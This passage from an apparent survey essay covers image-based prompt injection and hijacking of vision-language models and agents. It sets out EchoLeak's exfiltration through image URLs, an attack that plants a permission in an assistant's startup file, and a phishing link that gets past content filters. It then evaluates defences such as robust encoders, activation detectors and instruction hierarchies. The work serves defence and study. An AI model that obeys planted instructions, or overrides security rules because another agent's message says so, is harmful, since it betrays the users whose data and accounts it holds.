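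More recent models have the same weakness. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 100 clips from operations and endoscopies, with questions such as whether a patient was bleeding or whether a needle was visible. Misleading text shown throughout the clip reduced the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 80% to 50%, and that of o4-mini-high from 65% to 24%. In clips without bleeding, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL fell from 70% to 3% when text claimed that there was bleeding.

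In the bleeding tests, the on-screen text contained a false finding but no instructions. A model that ignored every instruction in an image could still have treated the finding as true, because its task includes reading the labels on a medical display. The researchers simulated all the attacks. A real attacker would have to break into the connection between the camera and the model, which is much harder than posting a photograph.

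Advertising is a more ordinary motive, and companies have already acted on it. Microsoft (2026) examined 60 days of links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts from 31 real companies. The companies hid them behind buttons that offered to summarise a page. Clicking one also sent the user's assistant an instruction to remember the company as a source to trust or recommend in future. Several prompts promoted health or financial services, and one came from a security vendor.

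The prompts were text in links, not images. Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how many worked, and it reports that the prompts' effect varied between assistants and over time. Its findings still show that third parties want this kind of output and will make some effort to get it. None of the requested text would break a safety rule. The prompt reaches the assistant as though the user had typed it, so even a model that ignored everything from outside sources might follow it.

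Attackers can do much the same with an image. In Schlarmann and Hein's attack, a photograph makes a model recommend a certain stock or political party many turns later. The attack worked on open models with only seven or eight billion parameters and no tools. The photographs also worked on two models that other teams had fine-tuned from Qwen3-VL, one for medicine and one for South-East Asian languages, about as often as on the original. An attacker doesn't need a high average success rate, because he can test his images beforehand and post only the ones that work. Schlarmann and Hein conclude that safety tests should check whether someone can quietly steer a model, as well as what the model refuses.

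### Harmless commands on leading models

Once a model has tools, its output may cause harm before the user can judge it. Chen and colleagues tested whether an attacker who controls only a picture could make leading models disclose private data or issue a command the attacker chose. They tested six models in two scenarios, each with 100 ordinary questions about images of documents.

In the disclosure scenario, the standing instructions contained an invented user's private details, such as health conditions and financial events, and told the model not to reveal them. The attack succeeded if the reply contained the specific detail the attacker wanted. In the tool scenario, the model was allowed to call one tool, but only if the user's request explicitly required it. The attack succeeded only if the model called exactly the right tool with exactly the right arguments, in the format that software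 executes, rather than describing the call or writing code for it.

| Model | Private detail disclosed (%) | Exact tool call (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90 | 47 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99 | 47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99 | 85 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 100 | 96 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 100 | 100 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 82 | 85 |

Disclosure averaged 95%. The target commands included paying a bill, deleting a code repository and giving a guest access to a smart lock. People ask assistants to do all of these things, so a model that always refused to do them would be useless.

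Being weak doesn't protect a model from hijacking, either. The three open models at the bottom of the table made the attacker's tool call at least as often as any commercial model. Some models must be too weak to produce a valid command at all, but nobody would give them access to a mailbox.

Resistance to jailbreaks doesn't seem to guarantee resistance to hijacking. GPT-5.2 was the hardest model to jailbreak in tests by Azulay and colleagues. In tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.5, a later model in the same series, made the exact tool call the hijacker wanted in 47% of cases. The comparison is loose because the models differ and Chen and colleagues searched far harder for an attack that worked.

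All the successes in the table came from legible text in the image. Chen and colleagues also tried three methods that optimise an image's pixels on open models in the hope that it will also work on other models. Two of these scored 0% on every model, and the third never exceeded 10%. So the results are good evidence of what visible text can do, but they give no reason to think that optimised images can do the same to a closed model.

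### What the 47% leaves out

For each case, Chen and colleagues searched for up to 50 rounds of 32 attempts each, or 1,600 queries. The 47% is the share of cases in which the search found a picture that worked, not the chance that a given picture works. A single attempt without search succeeded in 4% of cases on Claude Opus 4.7, 6% on GPT-5.5 and 32% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. On Claude Opus 4.7, half of the successful searches took 17 rounds or more, or over 500 queries.

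The search also used the user's actual question, which a third party normally can't see. When the researchers moved text developed for one question onto another picture with a different question, it worked in 30% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 56% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Text developed on Claude Opus 4.7 worked in 20% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures are probably closer to what a third party could expect.

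In every test, the picture was part of the user's message, as if she had uploaded it herself. The bicycle buyer's assistant finds the photograph on a web page, so it would normally reach the model as a tool result. Chen and colleagues didn't test this, but they expect the attack to work less well because developers train models to give less weight to tool results than to user messages.

The 95% disclosure rate measures how often the model broke a rule about secrecy. The reply in that scenario went to the user, so at worst she would have seen her own medical history. Whether anyone else could have read the reply depends on the rest of the system.

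### A planted permission

Chen and colleagues also attacked an agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools. They simulated OpenClaw, an assistant that runs on its owner's computer and answers messages in chat services. The simulated assistant was in a public Discord channel, where any member could write to it. The attacker was another member, and the victim was the owner.

The attacker wanted the assistant to overwrite one of the files it loads at startup, adding a sentence that permitted something the owner had not allowed. The sentence might, for example, approve connections to a certain company's servers. It would look unremarkable, but the assistant would treat it as the owner's instruction until somebody removed it.

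An attack using only text succeeded 32% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro and never on GPT-5.5. Adding a picture raised the success rate to 100% on Gemini and 90% on GPT-5.5. The researchers then sent one message and one picture to a real OpenClaw assistant, which downloaded and ran a malicious script.

The picture clearly added a lot, but the message also contributed, so these figures don't show how well a picture would work alone. The trial on the real assistant shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it would succeed. Chen and colleagues tried several defences in the document tests, which reduced the attacks' success rates unevenly.

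### When private data reaches the attacker

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gives three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through a model:

- The system has access to private data.
- It reads untrusted content, which can be text or images.
- It has some way to send information out.

If the model discloses a secret with probability a, and a disclosed secret reaches the attacker with probability b, the chance of theft is a × b. If b is zero, no theft occurs even with a disclosure rate of 95%.

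Email is an obvious outward channel, but Willison adds that any request to a website can also carry data, including a request to load an image, and so can a link if the user clicks it. A single tool can meet all three conditions. He describes a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store code, that could read public comments anyone can post, access private code, and publish changes where a stranger would see them.

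Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found this kind of weakness, beginning with ChatGPT in April 2023. He writes that the companies promptly fixed nearly all of these weaknesses, usually by closing the channel through which data could be sent out. Such a fix stops the theft but may leave the model as easy to hijack as before. It also doesn't protect users who connect several tools themselves and create a new channel that no company has checked.

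His conditions concern theft, and other harms need fewer of them.

| Harm | Untrusted content | Private data | Outward channel | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger receives the buyer's inbox | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| The buyer loses an appointment | Yes | No | No | A tool that can delete appointments |
| The buyer pays too much for a bad bicycle | Yes | No | No | A buyer who believes the assistant |

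An operator who removes the outward channel has therefore dealt with the first row only.

### EchoLeak

A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to an employee's email and files, shows how easy it is to overlook an outward channel. Researchers at the security company Aim found the flaw and named it EchoLeak. The paper *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how it worked.

1. An outsider sends an employee an email that looks like normal business.
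2. Later the employee asks Copilot a question about work, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents.
3. Following instructions in the email, Copilot puts a reference to an image in its answer. The image's web address contains confidential details from the documents.
4. The program that displays the answer tries to load the image, and its request takes the details to the attacker.

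The employee doesn't click on anything and sees at most what looks like a broken image. Ravia (2025) calls the technique an "LLM Scope Violation" in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, the report from Aim's research team. Text from outside the company had made the model use data from inside it.

Reddy and Gujral point out that Copilot couldn't send email by itself. Someone reading its list of tools might well have concluded that it couldn't send data out, but data could leave through the software that displayed its answers. So even the encyclopedia, which has no tools, could leak a private conversation if the program around it loaded images from any address the model wrote.

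The answer that Copilot produced would also have passed a test for harmful content, because it contained a project summary and a web address. The attack did have to get past Microsoft's filters, but those were designed to detect planted instructions and outside links, not dangerous knowledge.

Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it in May, and both made it public on 11 June. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a working product, but the only known thefts were demonstrations by researchers.

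*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw of this kind in Copilot, from February 2024. That attack also arrived by email, but the data left only if the employee clicked on a link, which EchoLeak did not require.

*Compositional Threat Analysis* also describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature that arose when a user connected it to Gmail. The service's own servers sent the request to the attacker's address, so the user's browser and her employer's monitoring software might have recorded nothing. Again, there was no sign of real victims.

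Both attacks began with text in an email rather than an image. They show what a hijack can lead to, but not whether an image could have started one in those products.

### A screenshot in a browser

Another 2025 report, *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* by Chaikin and Sahib, does involve images. They tested Comet, a web browser from the company Perplexity with a built-in assistant that users can ask about screenshots of a page. They put instructions on a page in text that a person would hardly notice, and the assistant followed them when a user took a screenshot.

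The researchers work for Brave, which makes a browser that competes with Perplexity's Comet. They published their findings on 21 October 2025, about three weeks after telling Perplexity, and gave no success rates. They couldn't tell whether Comet's model read the picture itself or whether other software extracted the text first, because Comet's code isn't public. If other software extracted the text, the attack was an ordinary text injection delivered through a picture.

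Their main concern is what the assistant can do afterwards. Browsers normally stop one website from reading another's data. But an assistant inside the browser acts as the user, logged in to all her accounts, so an instruction on one site can direct it to her bank or email. They found that in Fellou, another browser with an assistant, just asking to visit a page sent the page's text to the model. In both cases, the attacker uses the access the user gave the model and gains nothing from the model's knowledge.

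### Whether "harmless" should include loyalty

Someone might object that a model that forwards its user's inbox to a stranger isn't harmless, because harmlessness includes loyalty to the user. The argument would then succeed only by defining harmlessness too narrowly.

The wider definition is sensible, and it fits what OpenAI and Anthropic say they want from their models. If "harmless" means "never harms its user", then by definition a harmless model can't harm its user when hijacked. But the definition doesn't tell developers how to build such a model, and refusal tests can't show that anyone has built one, because a jailbreak rate measures only part of what the definition requires.

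Willison says that developers who confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking often ignore prompt injection because they see a leaked napalm recipe as the model company's problem.

Loyalty to the user wouldn't be enough to prevent harm, because a loyal assistant that mistakes the seller's instruction for the buyer's will still carry it out. The models misled by the false text in the surgical clips gave wrong answers about the patient, even though they weren't serving anyone else's interests. A surgeon who trusted those answers would have been misled too.

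### Whether phishing does the same

The bicycle seller could also lie in his listing, and a thief could email the buyer a link to a fake login page. Both have worked for decades without any AI. Just as the gain from a jailbreak depends on what the user could have done otherwise, the added harm of a hijack is

harm with the hijack − harm the attacker could do without it

and the second term is often large.

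Hijacking makes some attacks easier because an assistant may already be logged in, whereas a phishing email has to persuade its reader to type in a password. Schneier, in *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers*, quotes an account of CometJacking, in which a crafted link made Comet's assistant access connected services such as email and calendars without anyone entering a password. In EchoLeak, the employee didn't have to open the attacker's email, so advice to look out for suspicious messages would have been of little use.

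A hijack can also hide where a claim came from. The buyer will discount a seller's praise for his own bicycle, but the same praise from her assistant looks like independent advice. Microsoft suggests that people don't always check an assistant's recommendations as closely as a stranger's. That seems plausible, but Microsoft's report includes no measurements of this.

Confirmed victims, however, are hard to find. Researchers discovered EchoLeak and ShadowLeak, and the companies fixed both before anyone was known to have used them. Criminals may find phishing easier for now. But the lack of known victims is weaker evidence that such attacks are rare than it seems, because a theft that leaves only a broken image on the screen may never be discovered.

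### Whether the worst jailbreak is worse

A hijack that steals a user's emails can seriously harm that user, but a jailbreak that helps someone build a biological weapon could kill a great many people. If developers had to choose between preventing hijacks and preventing the most dangerous jailbreaks, that difference might justify preventing the jailbreaks, even if hijacks were far more common.

This is a good reason to keep working on refusals, and it is consistent with the argument about harmless models. Refusals can be insufficient against hijacking even if hijacking is not the greater danger.

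The worst harm a hijack can do depends mainly on what people connect to the model. A model that sorts email today can lose some of it. The same model in charge of a company's payments could lose the company's money, and a model that advises surgeons could contribute to a death. Capability matters too, because a more capable model can carry out more complicated instructions for whoever controls it. But an operator can connect another account in an afternoon, which increases the harm a hijack could do without changing the model or how often it refuses.

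## Defences that judge content or clean the image

A company that runs a VLM can check requests and replies for dangerous content, or it can try to undo an attacker's changes to the pixels. Checking content suits the case of the man with the poison question, because his request and the answer he wants are both recognisably about poison. Cleaning the image works better for the bicycle buyer, since nothing she asks or reads has to look dangerous.

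### Refusal training for images

Developers can extend refusal training to images by adding examples in which a harmful request accompanies a picture or appears inside one, and the right response is to decline. *The Safety Reminder* (Tang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) says that this may make the model worse at harmless tasks, and that the aim of refusing can conflict with that of being useful. It adds that optimised images easily get around this training, and cites a 2025 proof by Ghosal and others that for any model, however its developer aligned it, there are prompts that will make it misbehave.

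Tang and colleagues noticed that two open models under attack often started a harmful answer and turned to warnings or a refusal only near the end, when users already had what they wanted. Their defence therefore checks the model at regular intervals while it writes. A small classifier uses the last layer's activations to estimate whether the exchange is harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the software inserts a short sequence of vectors trained to turn a half-written harmful answer into a refusal.

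Tang and colleagues report that this defence significantly reduces the number of successful attacks. They tested it on three sets of harmful requests and on images made by Qi and colleagues' method, with perturbation budgets from 32/255 to 128/255. All of these attacks were refusal bypasses. If a doctored photograph makes an assistant recommend the seller's bicycle, the classifier has no harmful answer to interrupt.

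### Why a content filter passes an ordinary link

A content filter is a separate classifier that checks the model's input, its output or both. It scores how likely the material is to be forbidden content, such as abuse or weapons instructions. If the score exceeds a threshold, the user gets a standard refusal instead of an answer. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) notes that filters are appealing because they require no changes to the model.

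Suppose the bicycle buyer asks whether a 54 cm frame would fit her, and her assistant replies:

"A 54 cm frame should suit you. The full size chart is at frame-sizes.example."

The seller's photograph caused the second sentence, and the linked page asks for her email password. But the filter scores only a measurement and a web address. An honest shop's assistant might write the same text, so a threshold low enough to block the seller's link would block honest links too.

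A list of known phishing sites would catch the link once somebody had reported it. The operator could also allow links only to approved sites, but that rule limits where the assistant may send people, whatever the reply contains.

### A detector that reads the model's activations

A detector can also examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, wanted to catch attacks that their detector had never met in training. It works in three steps:

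1. At each layer of the model, a simple classifier converts the activations e into the probability that the model treats the input as unsafe, σ(w · e + b). Here w and b are learned numbers, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The researchers trained these classifiers on 100 pairs of harmless and harmful questions with matching pictures, none of them altered by an attack.
2. The detector keeps the layers whose classifiers are at least 90% accurate and collects their probabilities in a vector S.
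3. A second network compresses S and tries to reconstruct it as Ŝ. It has learned only from harmless inputs, so it reconstructs other patterns badly. The detector flags the input if the error ‖Ŝ − S‖² is too large.

The method relies on signs in the model's middle layers that a request is harmful. These signs remain even when an attack stops the model from refusing.

Liang and colleagues tested the detector on three open models with five attacks. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a larger error than a randomly chosen harmless input. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The first two score columns average over the five attacks, using harmless questions from two benchmarks.

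| Model | Average with SEED-Bench | Average with MM-Vet2 | Worst attack with MM-Vet2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 0.9999 | 0.9798 | 0.9636 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.9999 | 0.9820 | 0.9355 |
| CogVLM | 0.9999 | 0.9677 | 0.8912 |

The attacks were the same in both tests, so the near-perfect scores are partly due to the choice of harmless questions. The difference matters because an operator has to pick one threshold. For LLaVA, the researchers set it at an error of 0.075, based on a third set of harmless questions. The average harmless MM-Vet2 question had an error of 0.107, so the detector would probably reject many ordinary users' questions at that threshold.

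Even a low rate of false alarms can be a burden when attacks are rare. With SEED-Bench, the detector caught about 99.9% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless questions. If one image in 10,000 were an attack, the detector would raise about 100 false alarms for every attack it caught.

All five test attacks were jailbreaks rather than hijacks. The detector might miss the seller's photograph, because the buyer's question about a frame is harmless and the layer classifiers may find nothing wrong with it. An optimised photograph might still disturb the activations enough to trigger the detector. But when Liang and colleagues gave the second network the raw activations instead of the probabilities of harm, its average score fell to between 0.151 and 0.483, worse than guessing. Unusual activations alone weren't enough to identify the attacks, so the detector's success seems to depend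 on the request being harmful.

### Noise and compression

An optimised image depends on fairly exact pixel values. An operator can disturb them by adding random noise or by compressing the image as a JPEG, which discards fine detail but leaves the contents recognisable. Neither step depends on whether the output is harmful, so both could in principle stop an image that makes the model produce a polite recommendation as well as one that makes it produce a recipe for poison.

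Bailey and colleagues tested noise and compression on their fixed-string images for LLaVA. Images with larger perturbation budgets withstood noise better. Patches designed to work anywhere in a picture held up best, surviving heavy noise and strong compression. These patches contained recognisable shapes, including text and objects, which the researchers suspect made them robust. If a person can still see a shape through the noise, the model may still be able to use it.

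The tests were small and didn't cover the leak or the jailbreak. Bailey and colleagues also hadn't built any of the images to withstand noise or compression, so an attacker who expected these defences could probably succeed more often.

*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* reports that strong random changes to the image raised an ordinary model's performance under attack from near zero to about the level of models with specially trained encoders. The changes only slightly reduced its performance on images that hadn't been attacked. The attacker had the model's weights but didn't know that the operator would change the image.

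Randomness may also help a user who uploads the same attack image repeatedly. Each upload becomes a slightly different input, so an image that fails once could succeed later.

### How a robust encoder learns

Another approach is to train the vision encoder so that small changes to the pixels hardly affect its output. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, did this for CLIP, an encoder from OpenAI that LLaVA and many other open VLMs use. If φ₀ is the original encoder and φ the one in training, their method minimises the following quantity, summed over many photographs x:

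L(φ, x) = max ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖², over all z with |zᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

The maximum represents an attacker. For each photograph, a program searches within the budget ε for the altered version z whose vectors differ most from those of the original. Training then adjusts the encoder to bring the two sets of vectors closer together. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) describes these as an inner step that distorts the vectors and an outer step that trains the encoder to preserve them.

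The formula has no term for the request, the reply or the category of harm, so it applies whether the attacker wants a poison recipe or a phishing link, provided the attack relies on small changes to a photograph.

The new encoder's output for an unaltered photograph also stays close to the original encoder's, so a developer can put the new encoder into an existing VLM without retraining the language model. An older method, TeCoA, trained the encoder to assign attacked pictures to a fixed set of labelled categories, which damaged its performance on other categories. Schlarmann and colleagues needed no labels, and their extra training took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

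### The same encoder against both attackers

Schlarmann and colleagues first tested attacks in which a third party tries to make LLaVA-1.5 output exact words. They used six target texts, including a web link and an email command, with 25 photographs for each. The table shows the percentage of attacks that produced the target text.

| Encoder | Attack budget 2/255 | Attack budget 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
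| Original CLIP | 100 | 100 |
| Trained with a budget of 2/255 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Trained with a budget of 4/255 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers ran each attack for 10,000 rounds of optimisation. The attack was much weaker with only 500 rounds, so a shorter test would have made an encoder look safer than it was.

The abstract's claim that such attacks are "no longer possible" with the new encoder is too strong. An attack with a true success rate of 2% would fail 150 times in a row about 5% of the time. The training doesn't prove this claim either, because its search for the worst z can fail to find it.

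They then ran Qi and colleagues' jailbreak against the same model, making new attack images for each encoder. The table shows how many of 40 harmful requests succeeded.

| Image | Original CLIP | Encoder trained with a budget of 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12 | 13 |
| Optimised, budget 16/255 | 24 | 15 |
| Optimised, budget 32/255 | 28 | 16 |
| Optimised, budget 64/255 | 36 | 23 |

The new encoder clearly helped, even against changes far larger than those it was trained on. But LLaVA complied with 13 of the 40 requests when the image was unaltered. At best, a robust encoder makes the model behave as though nobody had altered the picture. That is what the bicycle buyer needs, but the man with the poison question may get his answer anyway if the model's refusals are weak. Schlarmann and colleagues call the jailbreak test preliminary and warn that it may overestimate robustness.

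The encoder also lowered LLaVA's performance without an attack. Its average score on two captioning and two question-answering benchmarks fell from 76.2 to 65.0, or to 71.1 with the encoder trained at the smaller budget. An attacker who cannot choose the model's words may still be able to make its answers unreliable. At 4/255, attacks meant only to spoil the answers reduced the average from 65.0 to 26.3, compared with 1.0 for the original encoder under attack.

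### Later encoders

Later work has improved considerably on Robust CLIP, which dates from early 2024. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder against attacks from the start instead of repairing a finished one, then trained the whole VLM on attacked images as well. On ImageNet, a standard test, their encoder classified 60.0% of images correctly under attacks that changed them by up to 4/255, compared with 35.4% for the stronger Robust CLIP encoder. It was also slightly better on unaltered images. Their encoder was larger and learned from far more data, so the training method doesn't account for all of the improvement. They report gains in robustness over earlier work of about 30% on captioning and 20% on question answering.

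*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* argues that keeping an encoder compatible with the original CLIP limits how robust it can become. Retraining the rest of the VLM around a different robust encoder improved question-answering accuracy under strong attack by 11.7% and captioning by 28 points on CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches human-written ones. Training the full model against attacks added another 4.3% and 1.9 points. The same training made a VLM with an ordinary encoder worse on both attacked and unaltered images. The robust models also produced much less toxic text under white-box jailbreaks, although they weren't trained against jailbreaks.

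*Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) reports smaller gains over Robust CLIP than some other successors, at 1.8 CIDEr points and 1.4% in question-answering accuracy at 8/255. These captioning and question-answering scores measure how well the model still answers under attack. They don't directly measure how often a third party could dictate a link or a command.

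### What a perturbation budget covers

If someone could prove that an encoder's output barely changes for any alteration within 4/255, that would be a strong defence against a seller who needs his photograph to look normal. Whatever pattern he chose within that limit, the assistant would respond much as it would to the original picture.

The guarantee would not cover a larger change, and protection can drop quickly when changes exceed the size used in training. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested the Robust CLIP encoder trained against changes of up to 2/255. The encoder correctly classified 70.6% of unaltered images, 44.6% of those attacked at 2/255 and 18.6% of those attacked at 4/255.

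The man with the poison question doesn't have to limit how much he changes the image. If he starts from random noise, there is no original photograph whose meaning the encoder could restore. The jailbreak results at 64/255 suggest that a robust encoder may still make his task harder, but no guarantee covers his attack.

Legible text is also outside the guarantee. Black letters on white paper change some pixel values by the full 255 steps, while a budget of 4/255 allows four. Robust CLIP's training objective even helps this attack, because it keeps the encoder's output for unaltered pictures close to the original encoder's, and a clear photograph of a written instruction is an unaltered picture. If the encoder preserved that output perfectly, the model could read the instruction as well as before.

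The robust encoders are worse at reading text. With the encoder trained at 4/255, LLaVA's score on questions about text in images fell from 37.1 to 27.6. This might make some instructions written in images less effective, but it would also make the assistant worse at reading things like receipts.

In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang and colleagues optimised images against their hardened model and noticed that the changes began to resemble written text, although the program had no instruction to produce writing. Text may be among the most effective changes still available once random-looking patterns stop working.

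### Attackers who know the defence

An attacker who knows about a defence can design his attack around it. This is called an adaptive attack. If P(success | a, d) is the success rate of attack a against defence d, the defence should be judged by

R(d) = max P(success | a, d), over all attacks a

A test on a fixed collection of old attacks takes the maximum over only those attacks, so the rate it measures can be lower than R(d) but never higher.

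Nasr and colleagues, whose results Willison described, ran this harder test on 12 published defences. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of them. The researchers used automated searches and a competition with more than 500 participants, and checked the successful attacks by hand. The table gives results for the automated attacks.

| Kind of defence | Tested against jailbreaks | Tested against prompt injection |
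|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | RPO: 98% | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching: over 95% |
| Further training | Circuit Breakers: 100% | StruQ: every case; MetaSecAlign: 96% |
| Filters | None | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor: over 90%; PIGuard: 71% |
| Checks that use a secret | None | MELON: 95%; Data Sentinel: bypassed in every case |

MetaSecAlign had let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks. MELON's figure is for an attacker who knew how it worked, and without that knowledge the rate was 76%. The original studies used different tests, so these numbers can't be used to rank the defences. They also don't measure how much computing power the attacks would need, because the researchers deliberately assumed an attacker with plenty of it.

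Several of the defences try to separate instructions from data rather than judge harm. The filters are more relevant to the seller's link. Developers had trained most of them to recognise known jailbreaks and injections, but many successful injections looked like ordinary office notes, and blocking those would also have blocked more legitimate text. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

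The automated attack on the filters received each filter's decision and confidence score as feedback. A user who wants a forbidden answer can at least tell when a filter blocks them, but a third party can get such feedback only by using their own account.

All of these attacks used text, so they don't measure how well noise, compression or a robust encoder would withstand an adaptive attack through an image. None was tested against Liang and colleagues' detector either. But the results give little reason to expect images to be easier to defend. Nasr and colleagues found that gradient-based methods were still unreliable for text, whereas such methods had reliably broken image defences for years. An attacker with the weights of both a VLM and its detector could optimise one image against both at once.

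Nasr and colleagues single out one method from image research that has given meaningful robustness, generating new attacks against the current model throughout training. Robust encoders learn this way, but they resist only the kinds of attack used in training. The detector and the random image changes have no comparable record. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't account for attacks designed to manipulate the model's activations, and the good result for random changes came from a test in which the attacker didn't know about them.

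## Defences that deny images the authority to give orders

The bicycle buyer wants her assistant to read the seller's photograph, which may show the frame size or a patch of rust, but not to follow any instructions in it. Several defences therefore start from the rule that material from a third party may inform an answer but may not set the task.

The rule applies even when the planted instruction looks harmless, so it covers the recommendations and routine commands that a content filter would pass. It also distinguishes access from permission. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid login may let an agent into a system without establishing what it may do there. The buyer gave her assistant access to her inbox, but this does not give a stranger the right to use that access through a web page.

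This rule doesn't stop the man with the poison question, because he is the user and is entitled to set the task.

### Training models to rank instructions

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, proposed training models to rank instructions by source. The operator's standing instructions came first, then the user's messages, then the results of tool calls. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, used two kinds of training example:

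- Where the instructions agreed, they split a request such as a 20-line poem in Spanish into parts and placed the parts in messages of different rank. The model learned to write the poem it would have written for the whole request.
- Where the instructions conflicted, the model learned to answer as if the lower-ranking one weren't there. The researchers treated every instruction in a web search result as a conflict.

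They applied this to GPT-3.5 Turbo and reported that its defence against system prompt extraction improved by 63%. Resistance to jailbreaks rose by over 30%, although the training included no jailbreaks. The model also refused some harmless requests.

Ranking instructions by authority can also affect a malicious user. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) treats a jailbreak as a ranking failure when the resulting behaviour conflicts with a higher-ranking instruction. If the operator's instructions forbid advice on poisons, they outrank a user's request for it. But the operator's ban then provides the protection, and denying the image authority adds nothing.

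OpenAI used instruction ranking in GPT-4o mini. Willison (2024) reported in July that security researcher Johann Rehberger saw little effect on common injections and advised developers not to rely on standing instructions alone to protect data or tools.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a later OpenAI paper, state the ranking as a formula. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies, and let Cᵢ be the replies that satisfy the i-th party's instructions, counting down from the highest rank. Then

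Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one reply is in both sets, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

The model should follow a lower-ranking instruction only if it can do so without breaking a higher-ranking one. Taken literally, this rule isn't enough to protect the buyer, because her assistant could list bicycles and also forward her inbox without breaking either instruction. The seller's instruction fails only if a higher-ranking rule bars the assistant from following any instructions found on web pages, which is how Wallace and colleagues handled search results.

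Guo and colleagues wrote simple training exercises in which a high-ranking message sets a rule, such as never revealing a PIN, and a short program checks whether the reply follows the rule. An attacking model writes a lower-ranking message, tries it on the current version of the defended model and revises it. The defended model is rewarded for following the rule. Some exercises contain requests that only look forbidden, to discourage the model from refusing everything.

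This training raised GPT-5-Mini's average robustness on 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against people who adapted their attacks, robustness rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so about 12% of those attacks still worked. With a safety policy in the standing instructions, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, which again shows that a written ban can restrain a user. The model's answers became slightly worse overall, beating those of o1, an older OpenAI model, in 66% of comparisons, down from 71%.

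Researchers are still extending the method. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trains models to follow a five-level ranking of instructions and weights violations by severity. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) uses pairs of incompatible text-processing instructions and reports gains on four benchmarks of realistic conflicts. It also cites an incident in which some agents treated messages from other agents as permission to override security rules.

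The seller's route is still less well defended than direct chat. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), prompt injections typed into the chat rarely worked on GPT-5.6, but those that came through tools and outside content worked more often.

An image takes the rank of the message that contains it. If a buyer uploads a seller's photograph, any instructions in the photograph get the buyer's rank instead of the lowest one, unless the model has also learned that images carry no authority.

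### ARGUS

Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *ARGUS*, leave the model's weights alone and change its activations while it writes. They first checked whether the activations show whose instruction the model is following. They gave the open model Qwen2-VL-7B a user's question and an image with a planted instruction, then appended either the right answer to the question or the output the attacker wanted. At each layer, a simple classifier learned to tell the two cases apart from the activations a, using

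σ(w · a + b)

as the probability that the model is following the attacker. In most layers it was right almost every time.

The learned numbers w also give a direction. Moving the activations against w makes the model more likely to follow the user, but moving them too far damages its answers. ARGUS therefore replaces a with a − αw, where

α = max(0, (w · a + b + τ) / ‖w‖²)

is the smallest step that brings the score w · a + b down to −τ, a safety margin on the user's side. If the score is already that low, α is zero and nothing changes. (For the first token ARGUS uses a fixed step.) Several different directions separate the two behaviours, so the researchers searched for the mixture that best preserved correct answers.

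The full defence has three stages. A detector checks whether the input contains a planted instruction, and the steering runs only if it does. Finally, a classifier checks whether the model is still following the attacker's instruction, and if so, the software replaces the reply with a refusal.

Earlier steering methods push a model towards refusing or towards recognising harm. Lu and colleagues observe that these methods can't stop a planted advertisement, because it isn't harmful. ARGUS probably has the opposite weakness, because it pushes the model towards the user's instruction, which is the dangerous instruction in the poison case.

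In the image test, the picture appeared beside a legible instruction to print random text. The instruction was worded differently from those in the training examples. The table gives percentages, except for the added time, which is in milliseconds.

| Defence | Attacker's instruction carried out | User's question answered correctly, under attack | User's question answered correctly, no attack | Added time |
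|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1 | 30.9 | 49.6 | 0 |
| Warning in the standing instructions | 10.7 | 38.2 | 42.7 | 6 |
| Instruction to ignore commands in the image | 31.5 | 24.5 | 49.4 | 2 |
| Random noise | 7.6 | 34.3 | 46.8 | 1 |
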